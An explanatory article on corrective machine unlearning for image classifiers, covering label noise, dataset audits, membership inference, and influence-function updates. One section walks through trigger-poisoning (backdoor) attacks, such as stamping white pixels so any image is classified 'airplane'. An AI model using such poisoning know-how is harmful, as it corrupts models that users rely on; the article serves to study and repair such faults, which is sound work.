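# Label unlearning and corrective removal of mislabeled or manipulated training data

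## Mislabeled and manipulated training data, and what the developer knows about it

Corrective unlearning changes a trained machine-learning model to undo the harm done by wrong or manipulated training examples. It is a branch of machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of particular data from a model without training a new one. Most of the research deals with classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, and mainly with image classifiers.

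Unlearning began as a response to deletion requests. When a person asks a company to erase their records, a model trained on those records still carries traces of them. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) credits Cao and Yang (2015) with formalizing the task, and privacy laws in the European Union and California have since driven much of the work. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) named the corrective problem. It asks what a developer can do after discovering that some training data was incorrect or tampered with, but identifying only part of that data.

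RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from the files of American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Researchers have used it since 2015 to train and test document classifiers, but the original release never defined the categories. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, wrote definitions and had seven student volunteers compare every page with them, which took about two years. They found that roughly 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with about the same rate in the 320,000 training pages. Several hundred of the pages are placeholders stating only that an image is not available online, and most of these are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 put every one of the 54 placeholders in the test portion under "advertisement", including 11 that the collection files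 elsewhere. The training had worked properly, and the classifiers had learned the pattern in the labels.

### How a classifier learns a wrong label

A classifier takes an input x, such as the image of a page, and computes a probability for each class. A large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ, determines these probabilities. Training adjusts θ to reduce a loss, which measures how far the output is from the recorded label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x; θ), which is close to zero when the model gives the recorded label a probability near 1 and grows as that probability shrinks. The training program takes a small batch of examples, computes which way each parameter has to move to lower the loss, moves them all slightly, and goes on to the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

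That formula does not include the true class. If a letter is labeled "memo", each training pass pushes the model toward predicting "memo" for it.

Early in training, one wrong label has little effect, because many correct examples push the same parameters the other way. Later, the model learns the wrong label anyway. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this change on CIFAR-10N, a version of the standard CIFAR-10 set of small photographs (50,000 for training, in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck) with labels from human annotators. About 40% of the labels in its worst set are wrong. After two epochs, the model's prediction differed from the recorded label on 39.5% of the examples checked, almost exactly the share that was wrong. After forty epochs it differed on 0.6%, which means the model now gave nearly every mislabeled photograph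 its wrong label.

A model has memorized an example if models trained with that example are much more likely to predict its label than models trained on the same data without it. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, which goes back to Feldman. A model can learn to label a typical cat photo correctly from other cat photos, but it has to memorize a cat photo labeled "dog". A large network has enough capacity to tie that label to whatever distinguishes the photo, such as the pattern of the sofa behind the cat. Once the network has memorized the label, the photo has a low loss and a confident prediction, just like a correctly labeled one, so the error is hard to find.

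### Kinds of label error

Label errors differ in how the wrong label depends on the example, which matters for repair. Santana and Cordeiro describe these errors by the probability η<sub>jc</sub>(x) that an example x of true class c is labeled j.

With symmetric noise, a label is wrong with a fixed probability η, and every wrong class is equally likely. If there are K classes, each wrong one has probability η/(K − 1). For ten classes and η = 0.2, a cat is labeled correctly 80% of the time, and is as likely to be mislabeled "truck" as "dog", at about 2.2% each. Few annotators make errors like this, but experimenters use symmetric noise because it is easy to produce.

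With asymmetric noise, the chance that a label is changed from one class to another depends on the two classes but not on the individual image. The usual version for CIFAR-10 relabels 40% of the images in each of five classes: trucks become automobiles, birds become airplanes, deer become horses, cats become dogs, and dogs become cats. Since CIFAR-10 has ten classes, about 20% of all labels end up wrong.

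In instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label also depends on the image. An annotator may mistake a dark, blurred photograph of a cat for a dog but label a sharp one correctly, so the errors are concentrated in images that are hard to classify.

Label noise is closed-set when the true class is among the dataset's labels and open-set when it is not. Santana and Cordeiro create open-set noise by replacing some CIFAR-10 training images with images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, and giving them arbitrary CIFAR-10 labels.

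Real datasets contain a mix of these errors. In RVL-CDIP, 5.17% of the pages fit none of the 16 categories, 3.84% belong in a different category, and 1.49% fit their own category and at least one other. About half of the errors are therefore open-set, and a developer cannot correct those by relabeling because none of the existing labels is right. The closed-set errors run mostly in one direction, so asymmetric noise is the closest textbook model. Of the 3,878 pages that Larson and Leach moved out of "letter", 84% were memos, whereas fewer than 2% of the pages filed under "memo" belonged in another category.

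### Interclass confusion and trigger poisoning

To test whether a method can repair a model, experimenters need to know the extent of the bad data, so they add it themselves. Two ways of doing this are common in the field, and Goel and colleagues use both.

Interclass confusion swaps the labels of half the training examples in each of two classes. With cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, 2,500 cats become "dog" and 2,500 dogs become "cat", which makes 10% of the training set wrong. A photograph labeled "cat" is then equally likely to show either animal, so the labels hold no information about the difference between them, and the model can fit the labels of individual cats and dogs only by memorizing them. The damage affects every cat and dog the model later classifies, and these inputs are called the affected domain. Goel and several co-authors devised the test in 2022, two years before they named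 the corrective problem, according to *Machine Unlearning*, the research group Precog's page on its own work. The test represents a careless or hostile labeling contractor, who can change only the labels, as well as guidelines that fail to explain how two classes differ.

Trigger poisoning, also known as a backdoor, requires an attacker who can change the inputs as well as the labels. In the BadNet attack, which Gu and colleagues introduced, the attacker stamps a small pattern on some training images and gives them all the same label. Goel and colleagues turn 0.3% of the pixels white at the bottom right, about three pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, and label the image as class zero, "airplane", even if it shows a frog. After training on 500 such images, 1% of the training set, the model classifies any image with this trigger as an airplane. These images are the affected domain. The model can still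 perform normally on other images, so an ordinary accuracy test may not detect the attack.

An attacker can poison a model without access to the developer's systems. Goel and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others on models trained on web data, including Wikipedia, which could be poisoned by manipulating a small part of that data. Other attacks leave the labels correct or aim to lower accuracy on all inputs.

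### How bad data comes to light

A developer who doubts the labels can have people check a random sample. A small sample is enough to estimate the error rate. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes an audit of 30,908 relabeled photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, in which 8.09% of the original labels were wrong. Two versions of the auditing procedure needed medians of 1,394 and 1,539 checks to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. But a sample of that size finds few of the bad examples. It covers about 5% of the data, so it catches about 5% of the errors, or some 125 out of 2,500. Catching half of the errors this way would require checking half of the data.

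The sample's one advantage is that the bad examples found resemble the ones missed, because every bad example had the same chance of selection. Goel and colleagues define the problem this way, assuming that the identified examples are a uniform random draw from all the bad ones.

Checking every label in RVL-CDIP took years, and the verdicts are still partly a matter of judgment. When several reviewers independently labeled the same 1,500 pages, they agreed substantially but not completely (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement). Full inspection did reveal problems that sampling had missed. Larson and colleagues had earlier estimated from 1,000 training pages per category that 8.1% of the labels were wrong, leaving aside pages that fit several categories. The full count for the training pages was 8.97%. The researchers suspect that some faults, such as press releases scattered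 over two categories, become visible only when many pages are reviewed together.

A developer can also learn of bad data when an outsider reports a compromised source. They can then identify everything from that source, but nothing from any other source the attacker may have used. The identified data may look nothing like the rest of the bad data, so results that assume it is a random sample may not apply.

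Automatic filters can cover more of the data. Confident learning, the best known, trains models on parts of the data, uses them to predict labels for the rest, and flags examples whose given labels conflict with the predictions. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) ran it on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. It flagged 5,440 images. Five paid workers reviewed each one and confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.83% of the set. Across the ten datasets in the study, about half of the flagged examples that workers checked were real errors, so a developer who deletes everything a filter flags can remove about as many correctly labeled examples as mislabeled ones.

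The filter also missed many errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had trained staff annotate the same images from scratch and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. The real gap is probably wider than the two figures suggest, since Northcutt and colleagues also counted as errors 597 images in which both the original and the suggested label were present. The 12% figure is itself open to argument, because Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new annotations with an older human relabeling and got error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%. The two relabelings agree on whether the original label is correct for 86% of the images.

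Filters do worst on systematic errors because, as Larson and Leach explain, they check each label using models trained on the same suspect labels. If letters are routinely labeled "memo", the models learn to classify letters as memos, and the filter accepts the wrong labels. Li and colleagues' measurements of confident learning support this. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On CIFAR-100, the AUC was 0.967 with 60% symmetric (random) noise, but 0.691 when 40% of the labels were changed to a similar class instead.

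The trained model's own predictions are even less useful once it has memorized its labels. On the human-labeled sets, flagging every example where prediction and label differ recovered at most 1% of the wrong labels. Li and colleagues propose flagging examples by where in the network their error signal falls, ignoring its size. This method recovered 31% to 72% of the wrong labels, depending on the model and dataset. Nearly every label it flagged was in fact wrong, but even in the best case it missed more than a quarter of the errors.

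### What the developer has in hand

The developer usually finds only some of the bad data. These examples form the forget set, which the developer passes to the unlearning method for removal or correction. All other training data is the retain set. The identified fraction, α, is the size of the forget set divided by the number of all bad examples, found and unfound. Schoepf and colleagues call it the discovery rate. For example, if an attacker has put a trigger in 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and the developer has found 50 of them, α is 0.1, and the retain set has 49,950 images, of which 450 carry the trigger.

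Experimenters know α because they planted the bad data, but a developer can at best estimate it by auditing a random sample to gauge how much there is in total. These definitions also assume that everything in the forget set is actually bad, which is true of planted data but often false of data flagged by a filter.

Once the developer has the list, it could retrain the model without the listed examples, but retraining is expensive, and the developer may want to keep a service running in the meantime. Santana and Cordeiro timed retraining and unlearning on a single graphics processor. For Food-101N, a set of about 310,000 food photographs from the web with an estimated 20% of labels wrong, retraining a modest network took 422 minutes. An unlearning method took 41 minutes and came within about one percentage point of the retrained model's accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong, retraining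 took 15 minutes and unlearning took just over one. Few developers would go to much trouble to save six hours, but a similar tenfold speedup would matter more for a model that takes weeks to train. These experiments do not show that the speedup holds for such models.

Retraining from scratch on the retain set is exact unlearning, because the new model is never trained on the forget set. Approximate unlearning updates the existing model with much less computation, such as a few more epochs on the retain set, with the aim of getting close to the model that retraining would have produced. It usually has no guarantee, so its users have to test the result. For a corrective repair, the main test is whether the model now gives the true label on the affected domain. Exact unlearning removes only the influence of the forget set. In the example with the white pixels, exact unlearning of the 50 identified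 images means training a new model on the remaining 49,950, and 450 of those still carry the trigger.

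## How success is judged: correcting behaviour versus deleting data

Retraining without the 50 identified white-pixel images fully succeeds as privacy deletion, because the new model never processes them. But the new model also learns from the triggered images that nobody found, so it will probably still label a frog with the white pixels "airplane", in which case the retraining has failed to correct the behaviour.

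### The privacy criterion

Privacy deletion is judged against retraining on the retain set. Training starts from random parameters and uses the batches in random order, so two retraining runs on the same data give different models. The criterion therefore compares how likely unlearning and retraining are to produce a given kind of model.

Let A be the training algorithm, D the full training set, F the forget set and R the retain set. A(R) is then a model retrained on the retain set, and U(A(D), F) is what the unlearning algorithm U makes of the original model. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) writes the requirement as two inequalities, which have to hold for every set S of possible models:

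Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[A(R) ∈ S] + δ

Pr[A(R) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] + δ

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses the same two-sided form. *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains ε as a multiplicative margin of error and δ as an additive one. When both are zero, the unlearning is exact. Suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01, and retraining gives a model that labels a certain photo "dog" in 20% of runs. Unlearning may then give such a model in at most 0.2 × e<sup>0.1</sup> + 0.01, or 23.1%, of runs and, by the second inequality, in at least 17.2%. An ε of 3 would let the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 20, which is a very weak guarantee.

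Goel and colleagues call this goal retrain indistinguishability. The definition comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation's output can reveal about any one record. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) names Guo and others (2020) among the first to apply it to unlearning. Researchers can prove such guarantees for simple models, but for deep networks the proofs need special training procedures or idealized conditions. According to *Attribute-to-Delete*, most work instead tests by experiment whether an algorithm meets the definition. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which reports on a NeurIPS competition, fixes δ at a small value and estimates an ε for each algorithm.

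Hsu and colleagues prove that even if the unlearned and retrained models satisfy both inequalities in the definition, an adversary may be able to tell them apart by altering the inputs slightly. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, over 7% of the forgotten images had barely altered versions that the unlearned model still classified correctly but the retrained model did not.

### Membership inference

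Researchers cannot directly compare two distributions over millions of parameters, so they usually test one consequence of the definition. If the unlearning worked, an outsider should not be able to tell forgotten examples from examples the model never trained on. An attempt to tell them apart is called a membership inference attack.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest membership inference attack. The attacker computes the model's loss on an example and guesses that it was used in training if the loss is at or below a threshold, because training lowers the loss on the examples it uses. The true positive rate is the share of forgotten examples that the attacker flags, and the false positive rate is the share of never-used examples flagged. After exact unlearning, the two rates are equal at every threshold.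 Studies often report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, which shows whether an attacker can identify even a few people with near certainty.

The never-used examples have to resemble the forgotten ones. If the forget set consists of mislabeled photos, the comparison needs other photos with the same kind of wrong label, or the attack will mostly detect the wrong labels.

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) sets the test up as a game. A challenger trains a model, unlearns the forget set, then flips a coin to decide whether to draw an example from the forget set or from data outside the training set. The adversary can query only the final model and has to guess where the example came from. The adversary may first train "shadow models", imitations that go through the same training and unlearning, to learn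 what traces the process leaves.

Most studies run this game on randomly chosen examples and report an average. Few random examples leave a strong trace, so the average hides the ones the model memorized. Naderloui and colleagues instead designed an attack for individual, vulnerable examples. They tried it on models that had unlearned by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack identified at least 20% of the forgotten examples on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 54% of selected short sequences from a text collection. Earlier tests had missed this leakage and made the methods look safe.

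They also separate two measurements that other studies tend to merge: whether an attacker can tell a forgotten example from a never-used one, and whether the model's output on a forgotten example looks like a retrained model's output. A model can do well on the first and badly on the second. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds little standardization across the field, so two papers that both report successful unlearning may have measured different things.

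### The criteria for correction

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, argued that protecting privacy, removing bias and resolving the confusion caused by mislabeled data each need their own definition of forgetting. Goel and colleagues built on this and defined success for correction by two accuracies. Let M<sub>α</sub> be the repaired model when the method received a fraction α of the bad data, and let x be a random new input with true label y:

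corrected accuracy(α) = Pr[M<sub>α</sub>(x) = y | x in the affected domain]

retained accuracy(α) = Pr[M<sub>α</sub>(x) = y | x outside the affected domain]

The reference for both corrected and retained accuracy is a model retrained without any of the bad data. Only an experimenter who knows all the bad data can build it. To compare methods, Goel and colleagues suggest finding the smallest α, the share of bad data identified, at which a method's corrected accuracy reaches a set fraction of the reference model's, such as 0.9. If the reference model classifies 90% of triggered images correctly, the target is 81%. A method that reaches this target only at α = 0.8 requires the developer to find 400 of the 500 poisoned images. In their experiments, retained accuracy depended very little on α.

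Even an unrepaired model has some corrected accuracy, because about one in ten CIFAR-10 images with the white pixels really is an airplane, and the attack fails on some others. In the experiments in *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024), unrepaired models scored 18% of what a clean model achieves on triggered images, averaged over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A reported score of 40% is therefore a smaller improvement than it appears.

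Measuring either accuracy requires knowing which inputs are affected. This is easy when the experimenter designed the trigger, but hard when an attacker wants a few particular inputs misclassified and hides which ones, or wants to lower accuracy everywhere. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need their own formulation.

Studies also differ in which images they test. When only a few labels were swapped, Goel and colleagues found almost no effect on new images, but the models still gave the wrong label to the mislabeled training images. They recommend checking the two sets of images separately. In the REM paper, Schoepf and colleagues measure correction on the corrupted training inputs and multiply it by accuracy on clean test images. The product is low if either score is low, so 90% on clean images and 10% on corrupted ones gives 9%, whereas the average would be 50%. Scores from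 the two research groups are not directly comparable.

### Why the two problems differ

Privacy deletion usually removes correct data, so some loss of accuracy is expected. A model trained on bad data learns something false, and removing that data's influence should raise accuracy on the affected domain and perhaps elsewhere. The gain on the affected domain is the purpose of a correction, but it doesn't count toward meeting the privacy criterion.

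People who request deletion specify exactly which records to delete, but a developer looking for bad data rarely finds all of it. When the developer misses some (α < 1), an approximate method that perfectly imitates retraining will also reproduce any part of the fault that remains after retraining.

Hiding whether a model was trained on an example matters only when the example is deleted for privacy. An attacker who finds out that a model was trained on a mislabeled photo has usually learned nothing harmful, so the developer can keep the photo, study it and train on it again with the right label. The developer also avoids the loss of accuracy that privacy guarantees tend to cause.

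For privacy deletion, the difficulty is mostly computational. Researchers already know how to get the right model and are looking for ways to do it with less computation. Correction adds a statistical difficulty, because the method has to use the bad examples already found to infer what the others have in common. According to Goel and colleagues, whether this is possible depends on how many bad examples the developer has, how many dimensions the data has, and how complicated the fault is. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and the forget set in their main poisoning experiment never exceeds 500 images. Results in learning theory suggest that when the forget set is small and the fault is well hidden, the task may be impossible with any amount of computing power.

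### An invented example

Suppose a ten-class training set includes 100 photos of cats from one animal shelter, all taken on the same blue blanket and mislabeled "dog". The trained model also labels new photos of cats on this blanket "dog", so such photos are the affected domain. The developer has found all 100 mislabeled photos, so α = 1.

One engineer changes the 100 labels to "cat" and trains the existing model a little longer. The relabeled model now classifies cats on the blanket correctly, but it has memorized the 100 photos and gives them unusually high confidence. Another engineer trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the ten classes for these photos. The effect carries over to new photos of cats on the blanket, so this random model picks a class for them roughly at random. For the membership test, the attacker flags any photo that the model gives a "cat" probability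 above 99.9%. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Retrained without the 100 photos | Relabeled model | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected accuracy (new photos of cats on the blanket) | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Retained accuracy (all other new photos) | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| The 100 photos: labeled "cat" | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| The 100 photos: labeled "dog" | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Membership test: flagged among the 100 photos | 1 | 80 | 0 |
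| Membership test: flagged among 100 never-used photos from the shelter | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ε is at least (with δ = 0.01) | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

The relabeled model succeeds completely as a correction, because its corrected accuracy equals that of the retrained model, well above the 81% that a share of 0.9 requires. It fails badly as privacy deletion, because the attacker identifies 80 of the 100 photos with a false positive rate of 1%. If repeated runs gave the same rates, the first inequality would be 0.80 ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × 0.01 + 0.01, so e<sup>ε</sup> would be at least 79 and ε at least about 4.4.

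The random model no longer shows the effect of the wrong label, since it outputs "dog" no more often than "truck". But it is right only one time in ten, so the correction has failed. It passes the membership test, because the attacker cannot tell the forgotten photos from the never-used ones. It still fails the formal privacy criterion, because a retrained model labels 90 of the 100 photos "cat" and the random model labels only 10 of them "cat", which puts ε at 2.2 or more. If the randomness had affected only the 100 photos, another membership test could have picked them out by the model's unusual uncertainty about them.

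### Removal and healing

In the example, both repaired models stop giving the wrong label, but only one returns to the right label. In *Potion*, Schoepf and colleagues call this return to the right label healing. Removing the wrong label is enough to defeat an attacker who needs one particular output, such as "airplane" for any image with white pixels, but it does not give users a working classifier.

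Some methods designed for privacy aim only to remove the influence of data, not to correct the model's behaviour. Bad Teacher, for example, trains the model to imitate a randomly initialized network on the forget set, which pushes it toward arbitrary outputs. Goel and colleagues found that it did poorly on both triggers and interclass confusion. The difference between removal and correction matters less with two classes, because a model that moves away from the wrong label can only move toward the right one. Goel and colleagues confirmed this on PCam, a set of images of lymph node tissue with or without metastatic cancer. SCRUB, a method from Kurmanji and colleagues that pushes the model away from its old outputs on the forget set, did much better there than on ten classes.

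Whether unlearning restores correct predictions depends on what else the model has learned. A model that labels a triggered frog "airplane" can still recognize ordinary frogs, so it can give the right answer once the trigger loses its effect. After interclass confusion, a model that loses the memorized wrong labels still hasn't learned the correct ones and needs better labels to do so.

Forget-set accuracy is the easiest metric to compute, but it doesn't reliably measure removal or healing. Pawelczyk and colleagues show why it misleads even for privacy deletion. If the forget set is an entire class, a retrained model gets all of it wrong. If it is a random sample of correct examples, a retrained model still gets most of them right. If the original model already misclassified the examples, nobody can predict what a retrained model will do. Therefore, no single value indicates success.

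When the goal is to correct behaviour, the meaning of accuracy on the poisoned images depends on which labels it is measured against. Accuracy against the recorded labels, most of which are wrong, falls whether the model is corrected or merely becomes random. It should not fall to zero, because some poisoned images carry the right label by accident. If the attacker chose 500 CIFAR-10 images at random and labeled them all "airplane", about 50 of them are airplanes, and a corrected model will still label them that way. Accuracy against the true labels is more informative, but a model can reach 100% by memorizing the corrected photos and still misclassify every new photo of a cat on the blanket.

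### Choosing settings without the true labels

Most unlearning methods have hyperparameters, settings that the developer chooses in advance, such as the number of steps or how strongly to change the parameters. A method can fail if these are chosen badly. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations per experimental condition for Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks the parameters that matter most to the forget set. They could have picked the combination with the highest corrected accuracy, but a real developer often cannot measure that because nobody has recorded the true labels of the bad examples.

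The usual way to choose hyperparameters is by accuracy on a validation set, labeled examples kept out of training. If the affected domain is small, this favors the settings that change the model least and leave the fault in place. Goel and colleagues therefore propose a score with two equal parts:

score = ½ × validation accuracy + ½ × share of the forget set whose predicted class changes

In the cat example, where every model has 92% validation accuracy, the score ranks the first three models sensibly: 46% for the unrepaired model, 91% for the random model and 96% for the relabeled model. But a model that labels every cat on the blanket "truck" also scores 96%, because any change of prediction raises the score, whether or not the new prediction is correct.

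In *Potion*, Schoepf and colleagues point out another weakness. About a tenth of the poisoned images in the example above are real airplanes, and the only way to change those predictions is to damage the model. Raising the share of changed predictions from 90% to 100% adds five points to the score, so the rule would allow validation accuracy to fall by up to ten points in exchange. Schoepf and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the sharp accuracy losses that Goel and colleagues reported for SSD. This is plausible, but they did not isolate the cause.

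Undiscovered bad data can distort the other half of the score, which measures damage to the model. If the developer checks for damage on data that contains the remaining 450 poisoned images, each one the repaired model classifies correctly counts as an error because its recorded label is wrong. This makes a successful repair look like a loss. Interclass confusion causes a different problem. If half the cats and dogs in the validation set have swapped labels, a model that perfectly separates the two classes matches the recorded labels half the time. A model that guesses between cat and dog does too, so both get the same validation accuracy on these images.

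Schoepf and colleagues replace the score with a stopping rule. They make the repair gradually more aggressive and stop once accuracy on the forget set, measured against the recorded labels, has fallen to 20% of its original value. They don't wait for it to reach zero because some of the images carry the right label by accident. The rule relies on the observation that models forget triggers suddenly and that serious damage to the rest of the model comes only afterwards. With SSD, it raised the average share of poison healed from 83.4% to 87.5% and cut the loss of ordinary accuracy from 5.7 to 3.8 points. Healing varied by more than ten points between conditions under either procedure, so the smaller accuracy loss is the more useful result. Random label errors may not show the same sudden drop, so the rule is much less well supported for them. It also detects only whether the model has stopped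 predicting the recorded label, such as "airplane", and not whether the new prediction is correct.

The surest remedy is to have people label a small sample of affected inputs and keep these out of the repair. With 200 such images and a corrected accuracy around 85%, the standard error is about 2.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish a successfully repaired model from one that guesses at random. A developer who found the bad data by inspection will often have the right labels already. This remedy does not help when the fault is a trigger that nobody has recognized, or when the right answer is not among the classes.

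*Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) proves that an (ε, δ) guarantee of privacy deletion can fail if the developer chose the original model's hyperparameters by cross-validation, which tests each setting on parts of the training data in turn. The chosen setting then carries information about the deleted records. A developer who only needs to correct bad data can ignore this leak and use the forget set to choose settings as often as it helps.

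### Where the two aims meet

When the developer has found all the bad data (α = 1), much of the disagreement between privacy deletion and correction disappears. The retain set is clean, and retraining on it is the reference for both. Open-set noise can be an exception, since retraining without those images sometimes lowers accuracy. In the cat example, the retrained model passes every test in the table. A method that reproduced the retrained model with less compute would pass them too, and the developer would not need to choose between the two aims.

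Pawelczyk and colleagues use this overlap to test privacy deletion with poisoned data. A poison is designed to have an effect that can be checked, while the effect of an ordinary record is small and hard to measure. They poison a training set, ask the unlearning method to remove every poisoned example, and check whether the effect remains. If it does, those examples still influence the model, even if a membership test found nothing. One of their poisons is pure random noise, which doesn't affect accuracy but can still be detected in the trained model.

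Checking whether the bad data still affects the model can prove that deletion failed, but not that it worked. The relabeled model in the example would pass a check for the wrong label but still reveal which photos it was trained on. The checks also measure different kinds of repair. For a targeted attack, Pawelczyk and colleagues check whether the model still outputs the attacker's label, which measures removal. For an attack meant to lower accuracy in general, they measure test accuracy, which is closer to healing.

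Other researchers propose one method for both purposes. Kurmanji and colleagues report that SCRUB was consistently among the best methods for privacy, bias and mislabeled data, each judged by its own metric, though in their tests on mislabeled data it received all of the bad examples. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RELOAD. On privacy tasks, the paper measures how far RELOAD differs from a retrained model in forget-set accuracy and membership-attack success. On corrective tasks, it reports that RELOAD works even when the developer has identified only 10% of the corrupted data. A model retrained with the other 90% still in its training data would normally keep the fault. If RELOAD removes the fault, the repaired model differs from the retrained one, and that difference would count as an error under the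 privacy criterion.

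## Correcting labels with a direct parameter update

A developer who finds a mislabeled example and knows its true label can fix the label and retrain. For some models, a formula can instead update the existing parameters to match the retrained ones, exactly or approximately. The formula comes from influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to estimate how much a single data point changes a fitted model. Koh and Liang popularized them in machine learning in 2017 as a way to trace predictions back to training examples. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, used the same mathematics to correct the model's parameters.

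### Deriving the update

Let L(θ) be the training loss summed over all examples, including any penalty on large parameters, and suppose training has reached the parameters θ* where L is lowest. Call the mislabeled example z, the same example with its true label z̃, and the loss on a single example ℓ. The derivation swaps z for z̃ gradually:

L<sub>t</sub>(θ) = L(θ) + t · [ℓ(z̃, θ) − ℓ(z, θ)]

At t = 0 this is the original loss, and at t = 1 the true label has fully replaced the wrong one. Let θ<sub>t</sub> be the parameters that minimize L<sub>t</sub>. Then θ<sub>0</sub> is the existing model and θ<sub>1</sub> is the model that retraining on the corrected data would give. At a minimum, the gradient ∇ (the list of the loss's slopes, one per parameter) is zero:

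∇L(θ<sub>t</sub>) + t · [∇ℓ(z̃, θ<sub>t</sub>) − ∇ℓ(z, θ<sub>t</sub>)] = 0

This is true for every t, so the left side stays constant as t grows. Differentiating it at t = 0 gives

H · dθ<sub>t</sub>/dt + ∇ℓ(z̃, θ*) − ∇ℓ(z, θ*) = 0

where H is the Hessian of L at θ*. Solving for dθ<sub>t</sub>/dt gives the direction and speed at which the best parameters start to move, and this is the influence function. The last step assumes that they keep moving that way until t = 1:

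θ<sub>1</sub> ≈ θ* − H<sup>−1</sup> · [∇ℓ(z̃, θ*) − ∇ℓ(z, θ*)]

If L curves upward in every direction, only this last step is an approximation.

The Hessian H is a matrix of how fast each slope of the loss changes as each parameter moves, so it describes how the loss curves around θ*. Where the loss curves steeply, the rest of the data tightly constrains the parameters and a small move balances the new gradient, but where the loss is nearly flat, the parameters have to move a long way. Multiplying by the inverse H<sup>−1</sup> converts the change in slope into the distance to move.

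Warnecke and colleagues call this the second-order update. To correct several labels at once, the developer adds up the gradients over all of them. Leaving out the corrected example gives the deletion update:

θ<sub>deleted</sub> ≈ θ* + H<sup>−1</sup> · ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

Their first-order update replaces H<sup>−1</sup> with a small number τ:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ* − τ · [∇ℓ(z̃, θ*) − ∇ℓ(z, θ*)]

The first-order update needs only the gradients of the changed examples, but the derivation gives no value for τ, so the developer has to try several and test the results. An ordinary training step on the corrected example would use only ∇ℓ(z̃, θ*), while the first-order update also moves the parameters away from fitting the wrong label.

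### Ten labels, one of them wrong

Suppose ten labels should be six 1s and four 0s, but an annotator recorded one of the 1s as a 0. The model is a single number θ, its estimate of the share of 1s, and the loss on a label y is ½(θ − y)². The total loss is lowest at the average of the labels, so training gives 0.5 instead of the 0.6 that the correct labels would give.

Each label contributes a slope of θ − y and a curvature of 1, so the Hessian is 10. At θ = 0.5, the wrong label, 0, has a slope of 0.5, and the corrected label, 1, has a slope of −0.5.

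Deletion: 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55

Correction: 0.5 − (−0.5 − 0.5)/10 = 0.6

Retraining without the bad label leaves five ones among nine labels, or 5/9 (about 0.556). The deletion update gives a slightly lower value, while the correction update gives exactly the retrained value.

The difference comes from the Hessian. Changing a label leaves ten labels with a curvature of 1 each, so the Hessian stays at 10 and the last step of the derivation introduces no error. Deleting a label reduces the Hessian to 9, but the update still divides by 10. Dividing by 9, the curvature of the retained data alone, gives exactly 5/9. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) analyzes this version of the update. Even exact deletion leaves the estimate below 0.6, because the deleted label should have been a one.

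The same reasoning applies to any linear model with squared loss, however many labels change, because its Hessian depends only on the inputs. With cross-entropy loss, the Hessian at a given θ also doesn't depend on the labels, but it changes with θ. The table shows both cases. For cross-entropy, θ is the log-odds of a one, and the table converts it back to a share.

| | Retraining | One update, squared loss | One update, cross-entropy |
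|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the wrong label | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Correct the wrong label | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.599 |

With squared loss, the first-order update reaches 0.6 only if τ is 0.1. A τ of 0.05 gives 0.55, and a τ of 0.3 gives 0.8. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, print the label-correction update with a plus sign in place of the minus, which would give 0.4 instead of 0.6 when τ is 0.1.

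The update does not correct wrong labels that nobody has found. In the example, the ten labels might really be seven ones and three zeros, with two of the ones recorded as zeros. Correcting only one of those two gives 0.6, the same as retraining with that label corrected, whereas the correct labels would give 0.7.

### What the certificate covers

For some models, Warnecke and colleagues can guarantee that an updated model is nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one. They use the (ε, δ) inequalities from privacy deletion but compare the updated model with one retrained on the corrected data.

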